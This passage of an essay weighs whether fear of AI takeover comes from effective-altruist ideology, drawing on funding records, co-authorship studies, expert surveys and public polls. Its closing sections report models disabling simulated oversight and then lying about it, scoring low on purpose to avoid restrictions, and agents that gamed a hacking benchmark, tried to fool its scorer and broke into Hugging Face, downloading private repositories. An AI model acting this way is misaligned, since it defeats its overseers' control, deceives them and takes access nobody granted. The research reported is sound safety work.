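people who made up their minds independently. When ρ is 0, a hundred researchers count as a hundred. When ρ is 0.05, they count as about 17, and when it is 0.3, as about three. Nobody has measured ρ among AI safety researchers who expect a takeover, or among AI ethics researchers who consider the chance negligible.

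## Funding records and citation data

Researchers who agree may also share a funder, which is one reason they could make similar errors. Grant records list sums and dates, and co-authored papers show who works with whom. These records show connections between people more reliably than interviews do, but they contain very little about what those people believe.

### Who pays for AI safety

The biggest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Tuna and Moskovitz still provide most of its money.

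In March 2017, Open Philanthropy gave $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) says the funder expected the main benefit to come from a partnership, since its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee safety and governance. Open Philanthropy received no equity. The grant page also discloses that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived in the same house as her brother Dario and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. According to Hoffman (2017), *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the grant was larger than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined. MIRI, which had worried about takeover for much longer, got $3.75 million over three years that October, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. So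 the largest early grant went to people building advanced AI, which fits Gebru and Torres's picture of one network that both builds AGI and warns about it.

Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund lasted from February to November 2022. EA Forum's *Future Fund* puts its grants at around $100 million. The fund's own mid-2022 count was higher, at $132 million, because it included investments. Of that total, this explicitly longtermist fund put about $20 million into AI, less than the $30 million it put into biological risks and recovery from catastrophes. Nick Beckstead, who helped run the fund, had earlier investigated the MIRI grant for Open Philanthropy.

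Spending has grown sharply since then. Coefficient Giving reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research.

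Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) has the best recent figures for the whole field, with totals for 13 funders as of 1 November 2026. Manifund doesn't say which funders have links to effective altruism, so the share of funding linked to the movement depends on which funders one counts.

| | 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 funders | $566 million | $1.85 billion |
| Coefficient Giving alone | 72% | 54% |
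| All funders with ties to effective altruism or the rationalist community | 98% | 79% |

The last row is a rough judgement. It leaves out the OpenAI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences (the foundation of the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy) and two European funders, Astralis and GTR, whose ties are less clear. Including Astralis and GTR would raise the 2026 figure to about 85 percent. Manifund warns that many of its numbers are best guesses and that some money appears twice, for instance when Coefficient gives to another funder on the list.

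The share is falling mostly because of the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, and Manifund expects it to give $250 million in 2026. By November, the foundation had not published a list of these grants. It is hardly an outside check on the industry, since most of its directors also sit on the company's board, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026).

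The total is less certain than it looks in the table. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety, of which Coefficient's $168 million would be only 22 to 37 percent. The $168 million excludes AI policy, but this probably can't explain the whole gap. Either Manifund's list misses a lot of money or the climate comparison overstates AI safety funding. Coefficient still called its own share "concentrated" and asked other donors to correct its blind spots.

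These percentages cover only philanthropy, but governments and companies now pay for safety research too. The UK's AI Security Institute has a pooled fund of over £27 million for alignment research, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among its backers. In October 2026 Nvidia promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for UK research on the safety and security of AI agents. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that a smaller fund backed by AI companies gave over $5 million to 11 projects, including one on catching AI agents that scheme against their users. The leading AI companies also employ many safety researchers, whose salaries appear in none of these totals. If those salaries were counted, the EA-linked share of all safety spending would be lower, perhaps much lower.

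An organisation with many funders can still depend mostly on one. FAR.AI, which published McLean's interviews, announced more than $30 million from "a diverse group of leading organizations" in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. Longterm Wiki (2026), a database that copies grant records, lists a $28.7 million grant from Coefficient to FAR.AI in September 2025. If the announced total includes that grant, Coefficient supplied up to 96 percent of the money. Another named supporter, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has also received money from Coefficient.

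### Fellows in Washington

Open Philanthropy also paid for people to work in government. It advertised fully funded placements of 6 or 12 months in Washington, starting in 2022, for people interested in AI and biotechnology policy. It later announced the first class of 15 fellows, who went to federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that received tax-exempt status in 2022, runs a similar scheme. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*, Horizon's fellows spend one or two years in places such as Senate offices, the Defense Department and the RAND Corporation, and Open Philanthropy was its first funder. Granted AI, which compiles tax filings, shows that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, which is 98 percent of the foundation money Granted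 AI lists for Horizon.

Politico brought the fellowships to wide attention in October 2023 with *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows. Fortune (2023) summarised this as "covertly wielding influence across Washington". "Covertly" is too strong for a programme that advertised for applicants and named its fellows on its website.

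The complaint about conflicts of interest is stronger. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, says fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest. He describes the arrangement as the AI industry putting its own staff into Congress. The money came from a foundation, but Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, so the foundation and the industry are not entirely separate. Horizon replies that it does not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for ideology. Coefficient has since tried to remove the financial conflict. Manifund reports that Coefficient announced in October 2026 that it would by default donate its equity in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. Donating the equity can't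 remove the funder's other interest, which is getting Washington to take catastrophic risks seriously.

The records show that the fellows had access, but not that any office changed its position because of a fellow. To find out, someone would have to compare the bills and hearings of offices that hosted fellows with those of similar offices that applied for a fellow but didn't get one.

### Who publishes with whom

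If the safety community formed its views in isolation, its members should rarely work with people who see AI differently. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller tested this in December 2025 in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 216 keywords from AI safety and AI ethics, and used a language model to remove irrelevant matches. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. About 45 percent used only safety keywords, 46 percent only ethics keywords, and 9.5 percent both.

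Roytburg and Miller then drew a network linking co-authors who each had at least two papers. They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were between authors from the same field. Random pairing would give about 50 percent, given the number of authors in each field, so the sizes of the fields alone do not explain the divide.

The divide between AI safety and AI ethics research is probably narrower than 83 percent suggests. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 percent of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2 percent of ethics authors' collaborations stay within their field. These three percentages fit together exactly if the calculation leaves out every author whose papers used keywords from both fields. The 83 percent would then describe only people who have always published in one field, and exclude the 51 percent of regular authors in the network who have not.

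The study's claim that contact between the fields depends on a few brokers is weaker still. Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 1 percent of authors sit on 58.0 percent of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers, and the top 5 percent sit on 88.1 percent. (The abstract attributes the second finding to 5 percent of *papers*, but the results are about authors.) When they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random among the same authors, the figures were 52.9 and 86.4 percent. A few prolific people hold together most scientific networks, so most of this concentration is not specific to safety and ethics. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs are connected within five steps, compared with 21.5 percent after shuffling.

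Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship because they consider citations a noisy measure of influence. Co-authorship is mutual, so their study can't show which field is shutting the other out. Anyone who takes the gap between the fields as proof that AI safety is an echo chamber has to say the same of AI ethics. Citations could be lopsided, with one field citing the other without being cited in return, but this study didn't count them.

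AI ethics and AI safety papers can address the same problems even when different people write them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers, up to July 2025. One of them read every abstract and assigned it up to three categories from a list of 60 ethics risks and 56 safety risks. Both fields studied opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, poor data transparency and malicious use. Only ethics papers dealt much with topics such as surveillance of workers or the right to appeal an automated decision, and almost only safety papers dealt with AI systems that improve themselves or collude.

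The safety papers discussed bad modelling choices, systems that do well only on their training data, and flawed tests more often than takeover. A researcher can work on these problems without having an opinion about takeover. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that safety abstracts have become more like ethics abstracts over time, but ethics abstracts have not become more like safety abstracts. A shift among safety researchers towards present harms could explain this, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that the cause may only be AI writing tools making everyone's prose sound alike.

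The two sets of papers are not quite comparable. The ethics papers all come from two peer-reviewed conferences, while most of the safety papers come from individual researchers and the websites of 35 laboratories and other groups. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out blog posts, so they missed LessWrong, where takeover is a much more common subject. They also left out funding, though they ask whether some funders encourage the two fields to fight.

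### What money can explain

Grants and worry about takeover can go together for several reasons. Grants might lead people to worry, worried people might give the grants, or funders might choose people who already worry. Critics often give the first explanation, but each one leads to different predictions.

| | What comes first | A recipient's views after the grant | If the grants stop |
|---|---|---|---|
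| Money creates the worry | The money | More worried | Less worried |
| Money follows the worry | The worry | Unchanged | Still worried, and may look for other donors |
| Money selects worried people | The worry | Unchanged | Still worried, but may have to take another job |

Large grants can't have created the worry about takeover, since Yudkowsky and Bostrom both had it by 2003, when there was hardly any money in the subject. But grants could have persuaded people who joined later. A graduate who takes a well-paid job in AI safety has a reason to keep believing that the job matters.

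The collapse of FTX in November 2022 would be a good test of whether grants keep people worried about AI takeover, because many people lost their funding for reasons unrelated to their views on AI. If grants do have this effect, those who lost them should have become less worried over the next year than similar people whose grants came from elsewhere. Grant databases can't be used to check this because they don't record anyone's views. Public warnings about AI multiplied in the months after the collapse, which doesn't fit well with a simple account in which money creates worry. However, ChatGPT came out in the same month as the collapse, and Open Philanthropy was still making grants.

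The growth in Coefficient's budget fits the view that funders give more as they become more worried. The funder says it is giving more because AI has improved quickly, coding agents have become useful and AI companies' revenues have risen sharply. But if the evidence were convincing donors in general, we would expect many new ones. An earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, from July 2026, noted that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been funding the field for a long time, and that newly convinced donors had given little. So the recent growth mostly comes from people who were already convinced. A few other donors have since appeared, such as the German investor Jan Beckers, who committed €50 million in September 2026, but Beckers had co-founded a foundation for technology risks three years earlier.

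There is much better evidence of selection, because funders describe it themselves. In 2017 Open Philanthropy wrote that OpenAI's leaders seemed "highly value-aligned with us". It had earlier disagreed with OpenAI's plan to distribute AI widely, but no longer knew of any clear disagreement by the time it made the grant. In Longterm Wiki's copy of Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, the first extreme risk listed is the "permanent disempowerment or extinction of humanity by misaligned AI". Coefficient's newest programme, for people who want to start organisations, automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI.

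Very few people make AI safety funding decisions. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient, says that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

Hiring can change the mix of views in a field without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 AI researchers think takeover is the greatest danger. A funder creates 100 full-time jobs in AI safety and fills 80 of them from that group. Now 80 percent of full-time safety researchers hold that view, compared with 10 percent of all AI researchers, and the higher figure mostly reflects whom the funder hired. The same happens in any specialty that attracts people who think its subject is important, so this is a reason to be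 careful with headcounts, but it doesn't show that the fear of takeover is mistaken.

Selection also explains a focus on catastrophes in general better than a focus on takeover in particular. Someone who worries about bioweapons or a dictator with an AI army can pass Coefficient's filter. Of the other funders, Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit that grew out of this community, lists AI misuse among its priorities, and GTR names concentration of power alongside loss of control. Grant databases rarely separate spending on takeover, misuse and tyranny, so they can't show whether the funders rank takeover as far above the others as critics suppose.

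A grant can also have several of these effects at once, as the one to OpenAI shows. Open Philanthropy chose an organisation whose leaders already shared its concerns. It planned for Karnofsky to visit about once a week and encourage more work on alignment. It also hoped the partnership would make such work more respectable elsewhere and improve the careers of people who did it. If that worked, Open Philanthropy selected people who already shared its concerns and also persuaded others who received none of the money.

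### The critics' and opponents' money

The same reasoning applies to people who reject the takeover worry. Gebru founded DAIR in December 2021 with $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center. She had already published her best-known criticism of large language models, so the foundations did not create her views. They chose a researcher whose views they liked, much as Open Philanthropy did. If selection by funders discredits the safety community's agreement about takeover, it also discredits any agreement among the critics these foundations support.

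Industry-backed opponents have far more money than DAIR. In August 2025, investors and AI executives launched Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI laws, with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Scribner reported that David Sacks, who advises President Trump, complains of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of groups linked to effective altruism. But Leading the Future's backers stand to make money if governments regulate AI lightly, which gives them a more direct financial interest in the outcome than a foundation that gives its equity away. Andreessen was arguing for faster AI development well before the group existed, so in his case too the belief came before the donation.

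The emphasis on takeover is hard to explain by the wealth of the TESCREAL movements, because Andreessen and Tallinn, both rich men from those movements, fund opposite sides of the argument. Tallinn mainly funds work to prevent extinction by AI.

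## Surveys of who expects AI takeover

Surveys can test the claim of influence more directly than grant records. If people stress takeover because of the TESCREAL movements, concern should be strong among people with ties to those movements and weak among people who know as much about AI but have no ties. If both groups are about equally worried, the explanation has to be something they share.

A good survey for testing this charge would ask respondents about their ties to the AI safety community, what they know about AI, and how they divide the risk between takeover, misuse and tyranny. No published survey seems to have asked all of this. Most ask only about extinction in general, which could result from an AI pursuing its own goals or from a terrorist using an AI that follows orders.

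### Machine-learning researchers

The largest surveys of experts are those Katja Grace has led for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, published in October 2025, lists waves in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, though the 2024 results were not yet out. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers the 2023 wave, in which 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues took part, about 15 percent of those Grace's team contacted. That wave is already dated, because AI has changed enormously since 2023.

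Each respondent got one of three questions about extinction. The general question asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second asked for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes that outcome, which is much closer to takeover. The third added a limit of 100 years to the general question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reuses the general question, reports that 1,321 people answered it in 2023, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The median answer to the question about control was 10 percent.

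These medians are inconsistent, because extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any cause. Different people answered the two questions, so no one contradicted themselves, but their estimates evidently depended on what the question brought to mind. Subtracting one median from the other therefore doesn't give takeover's share of the risk.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, objected that the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes him calling such notions a smokescreen that hides more urgent problems. His objection is a fair criticism of the general question, but less so of the one about control. Critics could also point out that AI Impacts is hardly neutral, since it began as a project at MIRI and has received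 money from Open Philanthropy.

Still, the answers make it unlikely that only insiders worry. The median was 10 percent, so at least half the respondents put the risk of losing control at 10 percent or more. If everyone outside the movements thought the risk was close to zero, at least half the respondents would have to be insiders. Insiders may have been keener to reply, but even if one in twenty of the people Grace contacted had been insiders, and all of them had replied, they would have made up only a third of the respondents. At least a quarter of the outsiders who replied would then have given 10 percent or more.

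People closer to the movements worry more. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 of the 117 he contacted replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would lose most of its value because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30 percent. His question differs from Grace's, but a threefold gap is probably too large for wording alone to explain. We would expect such a gap if the movements influenced their members' views, but also if people who were already worried were more likely to join.

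Self-selection can be very strong even when no job or grant is involved. The audience at the Harvard event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* had a median estimate of around 50 percent before anyone spoke, higher than the median among the professionals Bensinger surveyed.

### Newer forecasts and ties to effective altruism

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts for the probability that, at some point before 2100, AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of humanity within five years (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The median was 2 percent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. An expert's friends and philosophy are the same in both scenarios, so they can't explain the fivefold difference, though they might affect which scenario the expert thinks is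 more likely.

The institute did not ask how this risk divides between takeover and misuse, but it did ask about a smaller disaster that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Forecasters most often expected AI to cause this through errors in critical infrastructure or through cyberattacks, and less often through its deliberate use as a weapon. None of these causes requires a takeover, but people may expect small and large disasters to have different causes.

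An earlier tournament by the same institute, in 2022, is one of the few surveys that recorded ties to effective altruism. About 42 percent of its experts had been to an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9 percent of its superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3 percent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent. The group with more ties therefore gave an estimate about eight times as high, as we would expect if those ties influenced forecasts. But the AI experts also knew far more about AI, and attending one meetup is a weak tie. It would be better to compare AI experts who had been to a meetup with those who hadn't.

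Even fewer surveys ask people how the risk divides among different scenarios. In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. Of the 135 they contacted, 75 replied. The respondents disagreed widely and no scenario was clearly ahead, which fits the dissent McLean later found in interviews. But three of the five named scenarios involved AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, and the other two were war and misuse, so even someone who found all five equally likely would have put more weight on takeover than on war and misuse combined.

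### Where safety researchers differ from their colleagues

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind these numbers. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The 111 who responded rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for five of the statements.

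| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

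Safety researchers are much less likely than the other groups to think people overstate the risks. But the groups hardly differ on self-preservation, which sounds like the most science-fictional part of the takeover argument. They differ much more on how soon AGI will arrive and whether an off switch would work. So a typical academic in this survey rejects the takeover argument mainly because of its first and fourth premises, which are about what people will build and whether oversight will fail.

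That pattern rests on little data. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, so they almost certainly come from seven people. With a group that small, the true gap on self-preservation could be zero or more than a full point. The gaps on AGI and the off switch are large enough that they are probably real, at least for these respondents. But most of the safety researchers came from one Cambridge fellowship, which also funded the survey, and Field reports respondents' jobs but not their ties to any movement.

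Field also tested what people knew. Among all respondents, 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name, and those who knew the idea better were somewhat less likely to think people exaggerate the risks. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. Familiarity with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, was more clearly linked to people's views. Of those who knew it fairly well, 15 percent thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

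Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research. A critic would explain the same numbers differently, by saying that people who spend time with the community learn both its vocabulary and its worries. One of the four safety terms on the test was "coherent extrapolated volition", which Yudkowsky coined. Someone who knows that phrase is well informed about AI safety, but has also very likely spent time on LessWrong. It is therefore hard to find people who are equally informed but have no ties to the community, as the test requires. Better questions would describe a problem in plain words and ask people to reason about it, so that an engineer who had worked it out alone could score as well as a regular forum user.

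### Disagreements on the record

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied public statements instead of using a questionnaire. They took 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026, and used language models to break down each guest's opinions about AI risk into conclusions and premises. They sorted the premises, including unstated ones, into definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and value judgements. Two people checked 200 of the resulting arguments and had no reservations about 196.

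They found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They compared opposing arguments to find the root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the speakers settled everything else. About 40 percent of these were about causes, 26 percent about forecasts and 19 percent about current facts. Only 11 percent were about values, although value judgements made up nearly 17 percent of the premises.

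One of their pairs is Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, another founder of modern machine learning. Both treat extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and thinks many good AI systems could restrain a bad one. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep modifying themselves, and thinks humanity would get no second chance. Neither position depends on wanting a posthuman future.

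If the dispute came from transhumanist or longtermist values, value disagreements should have been common. The method can detect them, since they made up about a third of disagreements in the podcast's debates about AI companions. But Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers hold their views, and the reasons people give may not be the ones that convinced them. People can also adopt forecasts from their community as easily as they adopt values. The sample is also limited to guests Fridman chose to invite.

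Arguments don't seem to change people's minds much either. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to argue at length. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 percent to 20 percent, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.1 percent to 0.12 percent. Something besides the arguments they heard kept both groups close to their original views. For the worried group, that could be the culture of the safety community, but the sceptics would need a similar explanation.

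### Public opinion

The general public has hardly any connection with the seven movements, but by late 2026 much of it was worried about AI. In a September Politico poll of 2,064 American adults, reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Of all those polled, 17 percent thought it almost certain that it could, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate. An AP-NORC poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) found that about 8 in 10 respondents wanted AI kept under human control.

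Most polls do not ask how AI would destroy humanity, but Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes close. It found that 73 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI might threaten human survival. 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

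So most Americans do not emphasize takeover, though a third lean towards doing so. A critic can reasonably say that this is what we would expect if the claim of influence were true, because people outside the movements are frightened of AI, but mainly of what other people will do with it. However, the question was about harm in general. Someone could expect people to cause most of the harm and still think that AI systems are more likely to cause a permanent catastrophe.

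It is also unclear how firmly people hold these opinions. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June, in which 27 percent thought humanity would probably go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Many of those who expected extinction may not have quite meant it, or may have thought there was nothing a voter could do.

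Politics also affects the answers. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this concern has risen from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives has barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent. Both groups have seen the same technology improve, so their politics, or the news they follow, must explain much of the difference. People's surroundings are shaping how much they fear AI here, for reasons unrelated to transhumanism.

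Public opinion can show that people do not need an unusual philosophy to find the danger plausible, but not that they are right, because few of them know how developers train or control AI systems. It is also not independent of the safety community, because people hear the community's warnings on the news. In the Politico poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing.

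### Hinton, Bengio and the problem of membership

Senior researchers who came to the worry late and from outside the AI safety community are a better test of the charge than the public, because they clearly understand AI. Hinton told *The New York Times* in May 2023 that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer did. He changed his mind because his own research, which tried to design computers that learn the way brains do, led him to conclude that digital computers have a great advantage. Thousands of copies of a model can each learn something different and share it by exchanging their internal settings, while people have to teach each other slowly, in words.

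*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts Hinton's estimate of the chance of doom at about 50 percent and LeCun's at zero, using a list that a campaign group compiled. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, so they are about equally well informed. None of them started out in the seven movements, so that background can't explain why Hinton and Bengio fear losing control of AI and LeCun dismisses that fear.

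In his May 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs May Arise*, Bengio argued that a superintelligent, autonomous system with a badly specified goal could be catastrophic, and that somebody might build one by mistake or on purpose. Later that year he wrote that he had once expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, but now thought 5 to 20 years more likely. He had some earlier contact with the safety community through a $2.4 million grant that Open Philanthropy gave his Montreal institute in 2017 for research on risks from advanced AI. But he did not warn the public about rogue AI for almost six years after that, so the contact did not have much effect on its own.

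Gebru answered Bengio's essay by placing him in the TESCREAL bundle. At the Truthdig event the same year, she said he had not belonged to it. Both statements can be true if Bengio joined the bundle by coming to believe that AI might go rogue. But then no survey could refute the claim of influence, because every outsider who started to worry about takeover would count as an insider.

Surveys of researchers outside the AI safety community can help test whether the expectation of AI takeover comes from that community's ideology. But if critics count anyone who expects takeover as a member of the community for that reason alone, no survey result can count against the charge, and the charge no longer explains why people expect takeover.

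Torres's later definition, based on wanting a posthuman species, avoids this problem. Researchers could also record people's ties first and their worries afterwards. For example, they could list everyone who published at a large AI conference in 2020, note who then had a LessWrong account or a grant from an effective altruist funder, and find out who, by 2026, had come to worry about takeover. If people with and without these ties had become worried at the same rate, that would cast doubt on the claim of influence.

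The critics' best reply is that people can pick up the AI safety community's ideas without belonging to it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was a bestseller, and Elon Musk recommended it to his followers in 2014. A researcher who gives takeover a 10 percent chance may have got the idea from a colleague who got it from that book, and may never have heard of the Extropians. This explains why some outsiders are worried without counting them as members. It would also mean that the 2020 list misses much of the community's influence, because it records accounts and grants but not what people read.

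But the reply makes the claim of influence much weaker. The claim is now that people worry about takeover because they came across an argument for it, which is also how people form well-founded beliefs. Critics would have to show that something other than the texts' reasoning persuades readers, such as an exciting story or a famous author.

Field tried something like this on a small scale. Each respondent read one of four short passages, assigned at random: one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Joy's warning from *Wired*, a vivid scenario by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the dramatic scenario had about as little effect as the news article. A few minutes' reading is a poor test of the effect of reading a whole book, or of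 hearing its ideas at work for years.

Grace's surveys suggest that the books had a limited effect too. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median researcher gave a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. The movements became far richer and better known over those seven years, so if their texts were steadily persuading the field, the median should have risen. Respondents tend to choose round numbers, so the constant 5 percent may hide some change. But AI also advanced from winning at Go to ChatGPT in those years without raising the median, which counts against the view that researchers' estimates simply follow the evidence.

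## Observed behaviour of AI systems

Critics have long objected that the worry about takeover rests on thought experiments such as Bostrom's paperclip machine, and many of the insiders McLean interviewed partly agreed. Records of what AI systems have done are a different kind of evidence, because they can support or weaken the takeover argument no matter who first made it. They mainly help test the claim that the worry is mistaken. They can't show that the worry originally came from evidence, because some people already feared a takeover in 2005, before the recorded behaviour.

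### The evidence up to the end of 2025

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed this evidence in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. In the report, "loss of control" means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This is slightly broader than misaligned takeover, since it could also start with a person deliberately telling an AI to escape. Loss of control would require an AI that can undermine human control, that tends to do so, and that people have deployed where it can do serious harm, such as in a power grid or a cloud computing platform.

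Most of the evidence came from laboratories. Some models, told to achieve a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Others scored lower than usual on ability tests when told that a high score would lead to restrictions. Models had also become better at recognising tests, so good behaviour in a test was weaker evidence than before. But when models misbehaved, they typically failed in basic ways or researchers caught them. Agents, AI systems that carry out many steps on their own, lost track of long tasks. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, though the length of tasks agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

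Bengio and colleagues also report that experts disagree widely. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report traces this disagreement to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will use it. Bengio and colleagues say that contributors differ on some points, but in the chapter on loss of control they don't say who takes which side. The contributors include Hinton as well as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology and so are unlikely to agree with him about takeover. The chapter describes the likelihood as uncertain and the possible severity as extreme.

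The review covered only evidence published before December 2025. Its description of agents that fail at long tasks went out of date within eight months.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main account of their behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

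OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Each had to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw and bring back a hidden string of data as proof. The tasks came from a benchmark called ExploitGym, whose makers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs can't be broken into in the intended way. Some agents with impossible tasks found a way to leave messages for each other. About 1,200 agents ended up using this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

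Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without doing it. But they expected the automated scorer to check the records of their work and fail them for cheating, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have handed in their answers and got full marks.

About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of this search. According to OpenAI's technical report, they got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

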